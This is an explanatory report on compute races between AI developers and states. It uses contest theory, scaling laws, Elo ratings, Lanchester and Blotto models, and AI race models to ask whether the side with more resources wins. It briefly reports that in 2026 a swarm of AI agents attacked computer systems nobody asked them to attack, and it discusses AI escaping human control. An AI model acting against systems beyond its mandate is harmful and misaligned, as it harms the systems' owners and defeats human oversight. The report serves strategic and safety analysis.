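# Compute races and contests between AI systems: does the side with more resources win?

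## The question and the terms it needs

In a compute race, companies or states try to acquire more computing power for artificial intelligence (AI) than their rivals have. This computing power, or *compute*, consists of specialised chips and the data centres and electricity that run them. It is the largest expense of the companies that build the most capable AI models. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, from the think tank IAPS, cites a press report that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spends nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries. *Why America Wins* (2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, put the ratio at six. States also compete for compute, partly by denying it to each other. The United States, for example, has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022.

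Much of this spending and policy reflects a belief that the side with more compute will beat the side with less. In *2028* (2026), the AI company Anthropic argues that more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, which produce better algorithms and, in turn, a durable lead in AI. Anthropic buys chips, sells models and campaigns for tighter export controls on China, so its paper is better evidence of what the competitors believe than of whether they are right.

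### Four links in the claim

The claim that the side with more resources wins has four links:

1. Competition drives spending on compute.
2. Compute yields capability.
3. Capability beats an opponent.
4. Beating an opponent yields lasting control.

Each part of the argument can be false while the others are true. IAPS attributes the spending on chips to the competitive advantage that compute brings, but companies might buy the same chips without any rival, because customers pay to use their models. If customer demand explained most of the spending, the rest of the argument could still be true, because a company with a large stock of chips might win contests whatever its reason for buying them.

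Compute may also yield less capability than its quantity suggests. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading US laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, roughly the square root of its compute advantage, because research is hard to split neatly into parts that run in parallel. A rival can also gain the capability by stealing a finished model, without paying for the compute.

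Whether more capability helps a side win depends on its opponent. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that any budget smartphone can now defeat the world chess champion. A supercomputer would therefore add nothing against a human player, though it might add a great deal against another chess program.

Finally, a side may win and gain little from it. In a newsletter essay, *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard asks how a marginal advantage in AI models becomes military domination when manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. Strategists call a lead large enough to dominate all rivals a *decisive strategic advantage*. Bauschard also asks those who expect such a lead why the winner would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh those other factors.

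The probabilities of the last three links multiply, so someone who gives each link a four in five chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the whole claim only about an even chance.

### Compute, effective compute and scaling laws

Engineers count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 operations by 2025. *Training compute* is what a developer uses once to build a model, and *inference compute* is what the model uses each time it works on a task. More inference compute can improve the answer, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists four ways to use it: repeated attempts, longer deliberation, search through partial solutions and checking of results.

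Inference compute also affects how many AI systems a side can run. Parrack argues that a country with nine times its rival's compute could run about nine times as many AI workers, even if both countries had equally good models. An advantage in compute can therefore mean a stronger player or more players. But a side's total compute can overstate what it has available for any one purpose. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes how a laboratory divides its chips among serving customers, advancing its models and safety research. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that the compute that matters for a country's AI development is the amount a single project can concentrate.

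*Effective compute* is raw compute multiplied by gains in efficiency, which raw compute alone misses, but there are two versions of the term. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research group Epoch AI, multiplies training compute only by software gains, which come from methods that get more out of each operation. If a new method reaches an old level of performance with a third of the operations, 10^25 operations with that method count as 3 × 10^25. Fogelson and colleagues also include hardware gains, which come from chips that deliver more operations per dollar, because they compare developers by how much they invest.

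An invented example shows how the wider version works. Suppose two developers start with the same effective compute, and each year chips deliver 1.5 times as many operations per dollar and software becomes three times as efficient. If the first developer keeps its budget constant, its effective compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If the second also doubles its budget every year, its effective compute grows ninefold a year. After three years the first has 91 times what it started with and the second has 729 times, or eight times as much as the first.

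Nobody knows the real software factor well. The Epoch AI article gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. It also warns that a single factor is too simple, because some improvements are worth more at larger scale. In one comparison, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Where that pattern holds, the side with more compute gains more from the same discovery.

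The link from compute to capability relies on *scaling laws*. A scaling law is an experimental regularity that relates the resources that go into a model to how well the model performs. Researchers train a series of models of different sizes, measure the error of each, fit a curve and use the curve to predict how a larger model will do. The usual curve for language models is a power law:

L = A × C^(−α)

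Here C is effective training compute, L is the part of the model's prediction error that more training can remove, and A and α are fitted constants, with α between 0 and 1. Multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts this error by the same proportion. For one standard set of measurements, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error takes about 90 times the training compute. At that rate, a developer with twice its rival's compute has an error only about a tenth lower.

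Such laws have held across a millionfold range of model sizes, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but they are observations and could break down beyond that range. They also don't predict how valuable a model will be to its users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though it had improved as scaling laws predicted. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, reports that many leaders of the top laboratories expect the laws to keep holding, while other researchers are more sceptical. A more basic limitation for the question of who wins is that the formula doesn't account for an opponent.

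### The Elo rating

A measure that does include an opponent is the *Elo rating*, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, use it for AI systems that play board games. If a player has rating R and its opponent has rating S, the player's chance of winning, leaving draws aside, is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((S − R)/400))

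For a player 400 points ahead, the exponent is −1 and P is 1/1.1, or about 91%, which is odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 800 points gives odds of 100 to 1, and a lead of 200 points gives about 3 to 1. The prediction depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change it.

Fogelson and colleagues explain the rating with a lottery. Each player holds tickets in proportion to its strength, and a single draw picks the winner. A player rated 400 points above its opponent holds ten times as many tickets. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 400 points, tickets grow in proportion to compute. If it adds only 200 points, tickets grow with the square root of compute, and a player with ten times its opponent's compute wins about 76% of games. Contest theory has a general formula of this kind, with an exponent called *decisiveness* that measures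 how strongly extra resources raise the chance of winning.

Elo ratings have no built-in ceiling, whereas a win rate cannot exceed 100%. A chess program rated 1,200 points above the best human would beat that human at odds of 1,000 to 1, and one rated 1,600 points above would do so at 10,000 to 1. Hardly anyone would notice that difference, but if the two programs played each other, the stronger one would win ten games for every one it lost. A lead can therefore be negligible on a *bounded* measure, such as the win rate against humans, and large on an *unbounded* one, such as relative playing strength.

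### Four kinds of contest

In this report, a contest is any situation in which one side's success is another side's loss and both can spend resources to improve their chances. The simplest kind is a race to build something first, in which the sides work towards the same goal without acting on each other and more resources shorten the work. Even a tiny lead can win the whole prize. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of a government contract that goes to whichever model performs best, which the developer with more compute might keep winning even after the scores had become almost equal. A race needs a finish line, though, and Anthropic doubts that the competition between the United States and China has one, so it prefers to call that competition "an ongoing contest for advantage".

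Chess, Go and Hex, a board game about connecting opposite edges of the board, are symmetric games. Both players have the same aim and the same kinds of move, so a single scale of strength usually ranks them well. Experimenters can give one player more compute and hold everything else constant, which makes these games the cleanest place to measure how much compute helps a player win. Conflicts outside games are rarely this symmetric or this easy to control.

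Attackers and defenders do different jobs. On a computer network, an attacker looks for a flaw that will let it in, while the defender tries to repair flaws, detect intruders and limit the damage. As Fogelson and colleagues point out, one model may be better at finding flaws and another at writing repairs, so no single capability score determines the outcome. The outcome also depends on the *offence–defence balance*, meaning the resources a defender needs to counter a given amount used by an attacker. Parrack expects the United States, with about nine times China's compute, to be able to set several AI defenders against every AI attacker. That would be enough if defence needed two or three times as much compute as attack. If it needed twenty times as much, an opponent that put all its compute into attack would still get through.

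Bargaining is only partly a contest, because the two sides compete over the terms of a deal that can benefit both. Resources matter largely because they affect what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose a deal is worth 100 units, and without it the richer side would have 30 and the poorer side 10. If they split the remaining 60 evenly, the richer side ends up with 60 and the poorer side with 40. The richer side would have three times as much as the poorer side without a deal, but gets only one and a half times as much with one. Anthropic's paper also makes a claim of this type when it argues that talks with China on AI safety have the best prospects while the United States holds a large lead in capabilities.

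### The main answers and the evidence for them

Five answers to the question recur in the debate:

- More compute decides: the AI Futures Project holds that compute outweighs talent and energy in the US–Chinese competition, at least if the crucial period falls in 2027 and 2028.
- Leads fade: Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a ceiling, a developer with a fixed budget eventually draws level with one whose spending grows exponentially, provided that both benefit from progress in hardware and software.
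- Attackers win cheaply: a weaker side may be able to break or steal what a stronger side spent heavily to build, and Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by theft.
- Nobody wins if the systems escape control: Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that AI is improving faster than people's ability to understand and control it.
- The race picture is itself mistaken: The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the story in which the first country to reach something like artificial general intelligence wins and the other loses.

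Several of these could be true together. A compute advantage might decide a board game, shrink on a coding test and do nothing to stop a thief. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic. The company argues for a large US lead in compute, while he argues for slower progress at the frontier. His fear also adds an opponent to the usual picture of two rivals. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. A *hostile AI system* is one that acts against the side in question, whether a rival directs it or no human does. Beating a rival company would not by itself give the winner any power over such a system.

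The evidence on this question is of very different kinds. Mathematical theory gives exact results, but they depend on the formula the theorist assumes for turning resources into chances of winning. Controlled experiments can vary compute alone, but they use simple settings such as board games or staged attacks on language models. Observations of deployed systems and national compute gaps cover real cases, but the side with more chips usually also differs from its rival in money, talent and security, which makes the effect of the chips hard to isolate. The record of wars and simulation games shows how material advantages have worked in conflicts between states, most of them without advanced AI. There is no record of a conflict between far more capable systems, so claims about one have to rely on strategic argument.

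Results can conflict even when no one has made a mistake, because researchers study different links of the claim, different kinds of contest or different measures. Fogelson and colleagues show how the measure can matter, using data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. They compare the most advanced models with models on a fixed budget, applying two measures to the same underlying trend. The gap in the length of task that a model can complete keeps widening, but the gap in success rate on tasks of a set length, from four minutes to four hours, opens and then closes.

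## What contest theory says about the richer side's chances

Economists who study contests start from a *contest success function*, a formula that turns the resources of each side into its probability of winning. Gordon Tullock used the most common one in 1980 to study companies that lobby a government for the same favour. If one side spends x and its opponent spends y, the side that spends x wins with probability

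p = x^m / (x^m + y^m)

The exponent m is the *decisiveness* of the contest. The odds of winning are (x/y)^m to 1, so a side with ten times its opponent's resources has odds of 10^m to 1. Those odds are about 3.2 to 1 at m = 0.5, 10 to 1 at m = 1, and 100 to 1 at m = 2.

| Resource advantage | Chance of winning at m = 0.5 | at m = 1 | at m = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 59% | 67% | 80% |
| 10 to 1 | 76% | 91% | 99% |
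| 100 to 1 | 91% | 99% | 99.99% |

In the lottery behind Elo ratings, a side with resources x holds x^m tickets, so a gain of 400 points per tenfold increase in resources corresponds to m = 1, and a gain of 200 points to m = 0.5. The resources a side needs to be nearly certain of winning depend heavily on m. For a 99% chance, it needs about 10 times its opponent's resources at m = 2, 99 times at m = 1 and 9,801 times at m = 0.5.

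The parameter m can be understood as a measure of how little luck matters. *Contest Functions*, a survey of the field by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. If the random factors vary widely, m is low. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery in which effort makes no difference. As m grows without limit, it becomes an auction that the side that makes more effort always wins.

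The formula treats a unit of resources as equally useful to both sides. If it isn't, one can multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for how well that side uses them. Effective compute is a correction of this kind. For example, a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's chips but software ten times as efficient would have an even chance of winning.

### Ratios and differences

In Tullock's formula only the ratio of resources matters. A side with 10 units against 1 has the same chance as a side with 1,000 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed an alternative in which the difference matters:

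p = 1 / (1 + e^(k(y − x)))

Here k has the same role as m. With k = 0.04, a side with 10 units against 1 wins only 59% of the time, because a lead of 9 units is small at that value of k. A side with 1,000 units against 100 is practically certain to win.

A side that spends nothing always loses under the ratio formula if its opponent spends anything, but under the difference formula it keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize. Hirshleifer thought the ratio formula suited battles under near-ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose their effect. He thought the difference formula suited conflicts in which the loser can find refuge, information is poor and the victor tires or gets distracted.

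The choice of formula also affects whether the sides fight at all. Suppose two sides will split a prize equally if neither spends anything on fighting. Under the ratio formula, either could take the whole prize by spending a tiny amount, so peace can never be an *equilibrium*, a situation in which neither side gains by changing only its own choice. Under the difference formula, a tiny amount gains very little, so peace can be an equilibrium. In Hirshleifer's example, with k = 0.04 and a prize worth 100 to each side, both spend nothing and take 50. If the prize is worth 400 to one side and still 100 to the other, the side that values it more spends about 66 and the other submits, spending nothing. The side that submits keeps about 7% of the prize, which is better than it could do by fighting. *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, a later analysis of the same model,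 adds insurgency and war to peace and submission as possible outcomes, and finds that better weapons start conflicts more often than they end them.

If a system's playing strength rises by a fixed amount with every doubling of compute, a given difference in strength corresponds to a given ratio of compute. Applying the difference formula to strength is then the same as applying the ratio formula to compute. Elo ratings work this way, which is why the ratio formula is the natural starting point for contests between AI systems.

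### The paradox of power

So far, each side's spending has been treated as fixed. In most conflicts, each side decides how much of its wealth to commit, and a richer side may commit a smaller share. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, argued that poorer contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones because they have good reason to fight harder.

In his model, each side divides its resources between producing and fighting (Heley, 2022, restates the equations in *The Paradox of Power*). Everything the two sides produce goes into a common pool, which they split according to the ratio formula. Suppose the richer side has 200 units, the poorer side has 100, and m = 1. Each side then does best by putting 75 units into fighting, which is three eighths of the richer side's resources and three quarters of the poorer side's. Together they produce 150 units and each takes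 75, so the poorer side ends level with the richer side even though it started with half as much.

The sides end up equal because they face the same trade-off. Each extra unit of fighting by either side takes one unit out of the common pool and, when both fight equally hard, raises that side's share by the same amount. The richer side could use its extra wealth to produce more, but it would have to share whatever it produced.

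Greater decisiveness (a higher m) helps the richer side only past a threshold. With these budgets, the two sides still end level at m = 2, although the poorer side now puts everything it has into fighting and each side ends with only 50. Above m = 2, the poorer side has nothing left to add, and the richer side pulls ahead. The richer side started with twice the poorer side's budget, but its income is more than twice the poorer side's only when m exceeds about 4.3.

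The common pool is a strong assumption. It fits plunder, or the political redistribution from rich to poor that Hirshleifer wanted to explain, better than it fits two AI companies that each keep their own chips and revenue. The lecture notes *Contest Models of War. The Paradox of Power* analyze a version in which the sides compete for a prize that neither owns. With m = 1 and equal fighting skill, the outcome depends on the size of the prize relative to the two budgets. The table applies the notes' formulas to a side with 1,000 units against a side with 100.

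| Value of the prize | Richer side spends | Poorer side spends | Richer side's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,600 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

When the prize is small, the richer side has no reason to use its greater wealth, since spending more than 100 would cost it more than it could expect to gain. When the prize is very large, both sides spend all they have, so they differ tenfold in spending as well as wealth. People who expect AI to give one side a decisive strategic advantage think the prize is enormous. If both sides believe this and act on it, the paradox of power does little to help the poorer side.

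Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith (1998), in *Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?*, studied how people behave in such a contest by running 24 laboratory experiments with 279 subjects. The subjects' choices were much closer to the equilibrium than to the cooperative outcome that would have made the group richest, though people who kept the same partner moved somewhat towards cooperation. The results supported the paradox. Because the experimenters chose the formula, the results are evidence about how people respond to it, not about whether it describes wars or markets.

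These models also cover only a single fight. In *Fighting against the odds*, Mehlum and Moene (2005) study power struggles in which the winner gets an edge in the next struggle, for example because a government controls the army. Winning is then worth more than the immediate prize, and the sides may fight harder as their strengths become more unequal, whereas one-shot models suggest they would fight less hard. A laboratory that could use its best model to build a better one would have this kind of edge.

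### Concentrating force

A contest success function treats each side's resources as a single total. Two older models cover contests in which a side has to direct its forces at particular targets.

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester described battles with pairs of equations, which Hwang (2009), in *Three Essays on Conflict and Cooperation*, reproduces. Let x and y be the numbers of fighters on each side, and let a and b measure how deadly each y-fighter and each x-fighter is. In the *square law*, each side's losses depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it:

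dx/dt = −a·y and dy/dt = −b·x

It follows that b·x² − a·y² stays constant throughout the battle, so an army's strength is the quality of its fighters multiplied by the square of their number. The law assumes that every fighter can reach the enemy and that several can aim at the same target. In the *linear law*, losses depend on the numbers on both sides:

dx/dt = −a·x·y and dy/dt = −b·x·y

Now b·x − a·y stays constant, and strength is quality multiplied by number. This law fits battles in which the larger side can't concentrate its fire because the fighters either pair off in duels or fire blindly into an area.

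Suppose 1,000 fighters meet 500 of equal quality. Under the square law the larger army wins with 866 survivors, and under the linear law it wins with 500. To match the larger army, the smaller army's fighters would have to be four times as deadly under the square law, but only twice as deadly under the linear law. Under the square law, an army also gains by fighting a divided enemy. If 1,000 fighters meet two groups of 500 one after the other, they destroy both and have 707 left, even though the totals are equal. Under the linear law the two armies would wipe each other out.

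Terrain can determine which law is more accurate. In the Wagon Box Fight of 1867, Crazy Horse's warriors attacked a US Army position up a narrow ravine, where the men in front prevented the mass behind them from firing. Similarly, a side that uses its compute to run more AI agents gets a squared benefit only if all of them can work on the same target without getting in each other's way.

Lanchester's equations don't include luck, so the stronger army always wins. Hirshleifer points out that they therefore amount to the ratio formula with an infinite m. Quality can still outweigh numbers. Hwang reports that the military historian Trevor Dupuy compared 81 engagements between Allied and German forces in 1943 and 1944 and concluded that the Germans consistently fought more efficiently.

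In the *Colonel Blotto game*, two commanders secretly distribute their troops over several battlefields, and the larger force wins each one. Suppose there are three battlefields, and one commander has 9 units and the other has 8. If the stronger commander places 3 units on each, the weaker one can place 4, 4 and 0 and win two of the three. But the stronger commander could beat that plan with 5, 3 and 1. When the two forces are this close, any fixed plan can be beaten, so both commanders have to choose at random among several.

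The advantage needed to guarantee victory depends on what counts as winning. If ties go to the stronger side, a commander with one and a half times the enemy's force can be certain of winning two battlefields out of three by dividing it evenly. To be certain of winning all three, the commander needs three times the enemy's force, because the troops on each battlefield must match the enemy's entire force. With 100 battlefields, the commander needs 100 times the enemy's force. A defender who has to guard every entrance against an attacker who needs only one needs the same kind of advantage, unless the defender can find out where the attack will come.

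### Play that money cannot exploit

In some games an opponent's wealth stops mattering. In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one player gains the other loses. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in any such game with two players and finitely many strategies, each player has a strategy, possibly random, that guarantees at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does. That result is the *value* of the game. If both players use such strategies, they are in equilibrium.

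Rock, paper, scissors is the simplest example. A player who chooses truly at random, with equal odds for each move, wins as often as they lose against any opponent. A supercomputer that modelled the player's mind and remembered every earlier game would do no better than a child, because there is no pattern for it to find. The same reasoning covers games of pure skill such as checkers, which Jonathan Schaeffer's team solved in 2007. A player who follows the solution never loses.

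The guarantee secures only the value of the game, which may be poor for a player who starts at a disadvantage. In a Blotto game with three battlefields, a commander with a hundredth of the enemy's troops can play perfectly and still lose all three. The guarantee also holds only while the rules stay fixed, so it doesn't help against an opponent who uses its wealth to buy extra moves or who attacks the computer the player runs on. With three or more players, two can combine against the third. In bargaining, where both sides can gain, a player who can't be exploited may still miss a good deal.

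Finding the strategy also takes a lot of compute. Nobody knows a perfect strategy for full-sized chess or Go, so programs play approximations, and more compute helps them make fewer mistakes or find their opponent's mistakes. A compute advantage should therefore help most in games that are far from solved, and not at all once both players play perfectly.

### Having to win every round

A high chance of winning one round can be a poor chance of surviving many. Suppose a defender has ten times an attacker's resources and m = 1, so that it wins each round with a probability of 91%. If the attacker tries ten times, the rounds are independent and a single loss is fatal, the defender survives with probability

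0.91^10 ≈ 0.39

The richer side is now more likely to lose than to win. At m = 2 it would survive all ten rounds 91% of the time, but at m = 0.5 only 6%. To have a 90% chance of surviving all ten rounds at m = 1, the defender would need about 94 times the attacker's resources in every round.

Repetition hurts the stronger side only because it has to win every round. If the majority of eleven rounds decided the match, the richer side would win more than 99.9% of matches with the same 91% chance per round. Chess matches use this kind of majority rule. A company protecting a model from theft is closer to having to win every round, since a thief who succeeds once can keep the copy.

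The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, but they often aren't. If every attack fails for the same reason, such as a missing password, ten attempts are hardly more dangerous than one. An attacker who learns from each failure improves its chances with each attempt, while a defender who can trace the failures may shut the attacker out. The calculation also gives the attacker its full resources in every round. That is realistic for compute, since chips can be reused after a failed attack, but not for soldiers or missiles.

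### When both sides spend more

Under the ratio formula, each side's chance of winning stays the same if both double their spending. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that in many conflicts the doubling would change the odds a great deal. They say the offence–defence balance can depend on how much both sides already spend, so it is not a constant like "three dollars of attack for every dollar of defence". In several of their cases, extra investment on both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

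One model starts with an invasion in which the attacker has to break through a front at one or more points, and the defender doesn't know where. An old rule of thumb is that the attacker needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. But only so many troops can usefully fit in one place. In the model, the defender spreads its army evenly and the attacker concentrates its own at a few points.

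The paper illustrates this with a front of ten points, each with room for at most one unit of each side's forces, and an attacker who needs a local advantage of 2 to 1. If each side has 2 units, the attacker fills two points, meets 0.2 units of defenders at each, and gets 1.2 units through. If each side has 4 units, only 0.8 get through. With 5 units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop the attack everywhere, even though the ratio between the armies is still 1 to 1.

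Two campaigns of the Second World War partly illustrate how a contest can depend on the scale of both sides' resources, though the counterfactuals can't be tested. France's Maginot Line fortified only part of its eastern border, partly because of the cost of extending it, and Germany avoided the fortifications in 1940. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that the defence would have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources. Before the Normandy landings of 1944, the Allies deceived Germany into spreading its troops over many possible landing sites. Germany could have defended all of those sites comfortably if both sides had had far larger forces, but with far smaller forces on both sides, the Allies might not have landed enough troops to achieve anything.

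Software is their other main case. A *zero-day* is a flaw that the software's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has N flaws, the attacker searches hard enough to find A of them and the defender hard enough to find D, and each finds a random selection. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so as long as neither has found them all, the expected number of usable flaws is

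A × (N − D) / N

If there are ten flaws and both sides put in equal effort, then when each side finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, meaning ones the defender has missed. That number rises to 2.5 when each finds five, then falls to 1.6 when each finds eight and to zero when each finds all ten. Once the defender has found every flaw, no amount of extra effort gives the attacker one to use.

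This hopeful ending assumes that the defender repairs the flaws it finds and that no new ones appear in the meantime, although programmers add new code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defenders have to find flaws faster than new ones arrive. They also point out that the defender could benefit sooner if both sides use similar automated tools, because they will tend to find the same flaws, and a flaw that both have found is of no use to the attacker.

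The pattern depends on whether the defender can ever block every route of attack. The authors doubt that a ship under missile attack can. If the defender fires one interceptor at each missile and each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting, then on average 5 out of 10 missiles get through, and 50 out of 100. The ship therefore takes more hits when both sides spend more. If the defender filled the sky with interceptors, they would get in each other's way. The outcome is less clear for drone swarms, because defending drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

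The ratio of the two sides' resources is therefore not enough to predict who wins. A side with nine times its rival's compute could be vulnerable at one level of spending and safe at another. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect AI to push conflicts along this curve, because AI makes searching for flaws and running large numbers of drones much cheaper. Their model doesn't show where a particular conflict now is on the curve.

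### The missing exponents

The results above depend on numbers that can't be derived from theory. Without a measured m, a tenfold advantage could mean a 76% chance of winning or a 99% chance. Researchers have measured the exponent for the board game Hex and, separately, how attack and defence on language models respond to extra compute, but these measurements may not hold in other contests.

Measuring decisiveness outside the laboratory is hard. Jia and colleagues found many theoretical derivations of contest success functions but few attempts to estimate them. Effort usually can't be observed directly, so researchers use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, which leave out morale, intelligence and logistics. Results can also affect effort, as when a basketball team that is far ahead rests its best players, and this makes effort look less useful than it is. To avoid this problem,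 Jia's study of the American professional league excluded every game in which one team led by 20 points or more after three quarters, along with the last weeks of each season. There are too few wars and technology races to exclude cases this way.

Hwang used battles from seventeenth-century Europe and the Second World War to test whether the ratio formula or the difference formula fits war better. In other fields, such comparisons have often been inconclusive. Jia and colleagues describe the leading formulas as practically indistinguishable in data, and cite one survey's conclusion that distinguishing two of them would take an unrealistic number of observations.

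The ratio and difference formulas give similar odds when the two sides are nearly equal, but very different odds when one side is much richer. With m = 1 in the ratio formula, k in the difference formula can be set so that both give a side with 110 units a 52% chance against a side with 100. At 120 against 100, the results still differ by less than half a percentage point. At 1,000 against 100, the poorer side has a one in 11 chance under the ratio formula, but only about a one in 5,000 chance under the difference formula.

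## Why rivals race for compute, and whether they are racing

Contest theory describes how spending changes each side's chances once the sides have decided to compete. The claim that the side with more resources wins also assumes that competition drives spending on compute. Each side could spend out of fear, because a rival's data centres look like a threat, or out of ambition, because only one side can win the prize. In both cases the rivals may together spend much of what the prize is worth.

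### How rivalry raises spending

In a *security dilemma*, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. The other state arms in response, which seems to confirm the first state's fears, and they may both end up poorer and less secure even though neither wanted to attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second problem is severe for compute, because the same data centre can be used to answer customers' questions or to train a model that finds flaws in a rival's software, and outsiders can't easily tell which is happening.

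*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) describes how the United States subsidised domestic chip factories and tightened its export restrictions, to keep the Chinese military from using advanced chips in new weapons. Meanwhile, the Chinese state was investing heavily in its own chip production. Export restrictions that the United States considers defensive give China a reason to build a separate supply.

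A winner-take-all prize raises spending even if nobody is afraid. Suppose two companies with equally good models share a market worth $100 billion. If customers divide according to quality, a small improvement might move one company from 50% of the market to 51%, which is worth $1 billion. If all customers choose the better model, the same improvement is worth $50 billion. States can also see AI as winner-take-all. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI will be "the ruler of the world".

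The spending can then eat up the prize, which economists call *rent dissipation*. If n identical rivals compete for a prize worth V under the ratio formula, with decisiveness m, their total spending in equilibrium is

m × V × (n − 1) / n

as long as m is low enough for such an equilibrium to exist. At m = 1, two companies competing for $100 billion spend $25 billion each, or half the prize between them. Three would spend two thirds of it and ten would spend 90%. At m = 2, two companies would spend the whole prize.

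The two companies could do better by agreeing to spend $12.5 billion each. Their chances would still be even, and each could expect a profit of $37.5 billion instead of $25 billion. But if one kept to the agreement, the other could raise its spending to about $23 billion, win 65% of the time and expect a profit of nearly $42 billion. Without some way to enforce the agreement, both go back to spending $25 billion.

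Stafford and colleagues note that research on patent races counts the losers' research spending as waste. Spending on compute is less wasteful, because a company that loses the race can still rent out its chips or use them to serve customers. This also makes racing less risky for each company, which may encourage companies to race more.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

A side can also gain speed by giving up caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this trade-off, and later work on AI races extends the model. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ and chooses a level of caution s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

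Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, differences in skill matter more than anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all n teams have chosen the same s, and one of them considers lowering its caution by a tiny amount ε:

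- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is ε × s × e / μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ / (e × n)

or full caution if the formula gives more than 1. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. More teams make the race more dangerous because each team is less likely to win anyway, so it has less to lose by being reckless.

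Which teams take risks depends on what they know about each other. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones can be careful. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader can be only as careful as its lead over the next team allows. At e = 1, a leader who is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of s = 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time. The table applies the model's formulas to teams with μ = 2.

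| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk if no capabilities are known | If each team knows its own | If all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In the model, teams are always safest when they know no one's capability, including their own, and lower enmity always reduces the danger. The other effects have exceptions. Adding teams can reduce the danger when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than only their own.

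The model explains why competitors might skimp on safety but not why they buy chips, because it fixes each team's capability from the start. It also assumes that the highest score always wins, meaning that decisiveness is infinite.

### When luck matters

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes that last assumption. Two states compete for a powerful military technology and choose their caution as before, but their chances of winning follow Hirshleifer's difference formula, with decisiveness m. If the states are evenly matched and one lowers its caution by 0.1, its chance of winning rises to 52% at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 99% at m = 50. States therefore have a much stronger reason to cut corners when luck matters little.

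Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is at its highest, a race is more dangerous if everyone knows everyone's capability than if each team knows only its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this holds only when decisiveness is high. In their main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information makes the race more dangerous only when the decisiveness exponent, m, is above about 6. Below that, it makes the race safer overall, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the extra danger when states learn they are close. Publishing how much compute each country has could therefore make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on the value of m, which nobody has measured for AI.

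Their historical examples illustrate both effects. In 1957 the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. When it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Also in 1957, the very public launch of the satellite Sputnik showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead in space, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite project he had let drift. These examples were chosen to illustrate the model, so they don't test it, but the missile case does show that a state can race against a lead that doesn't exist.

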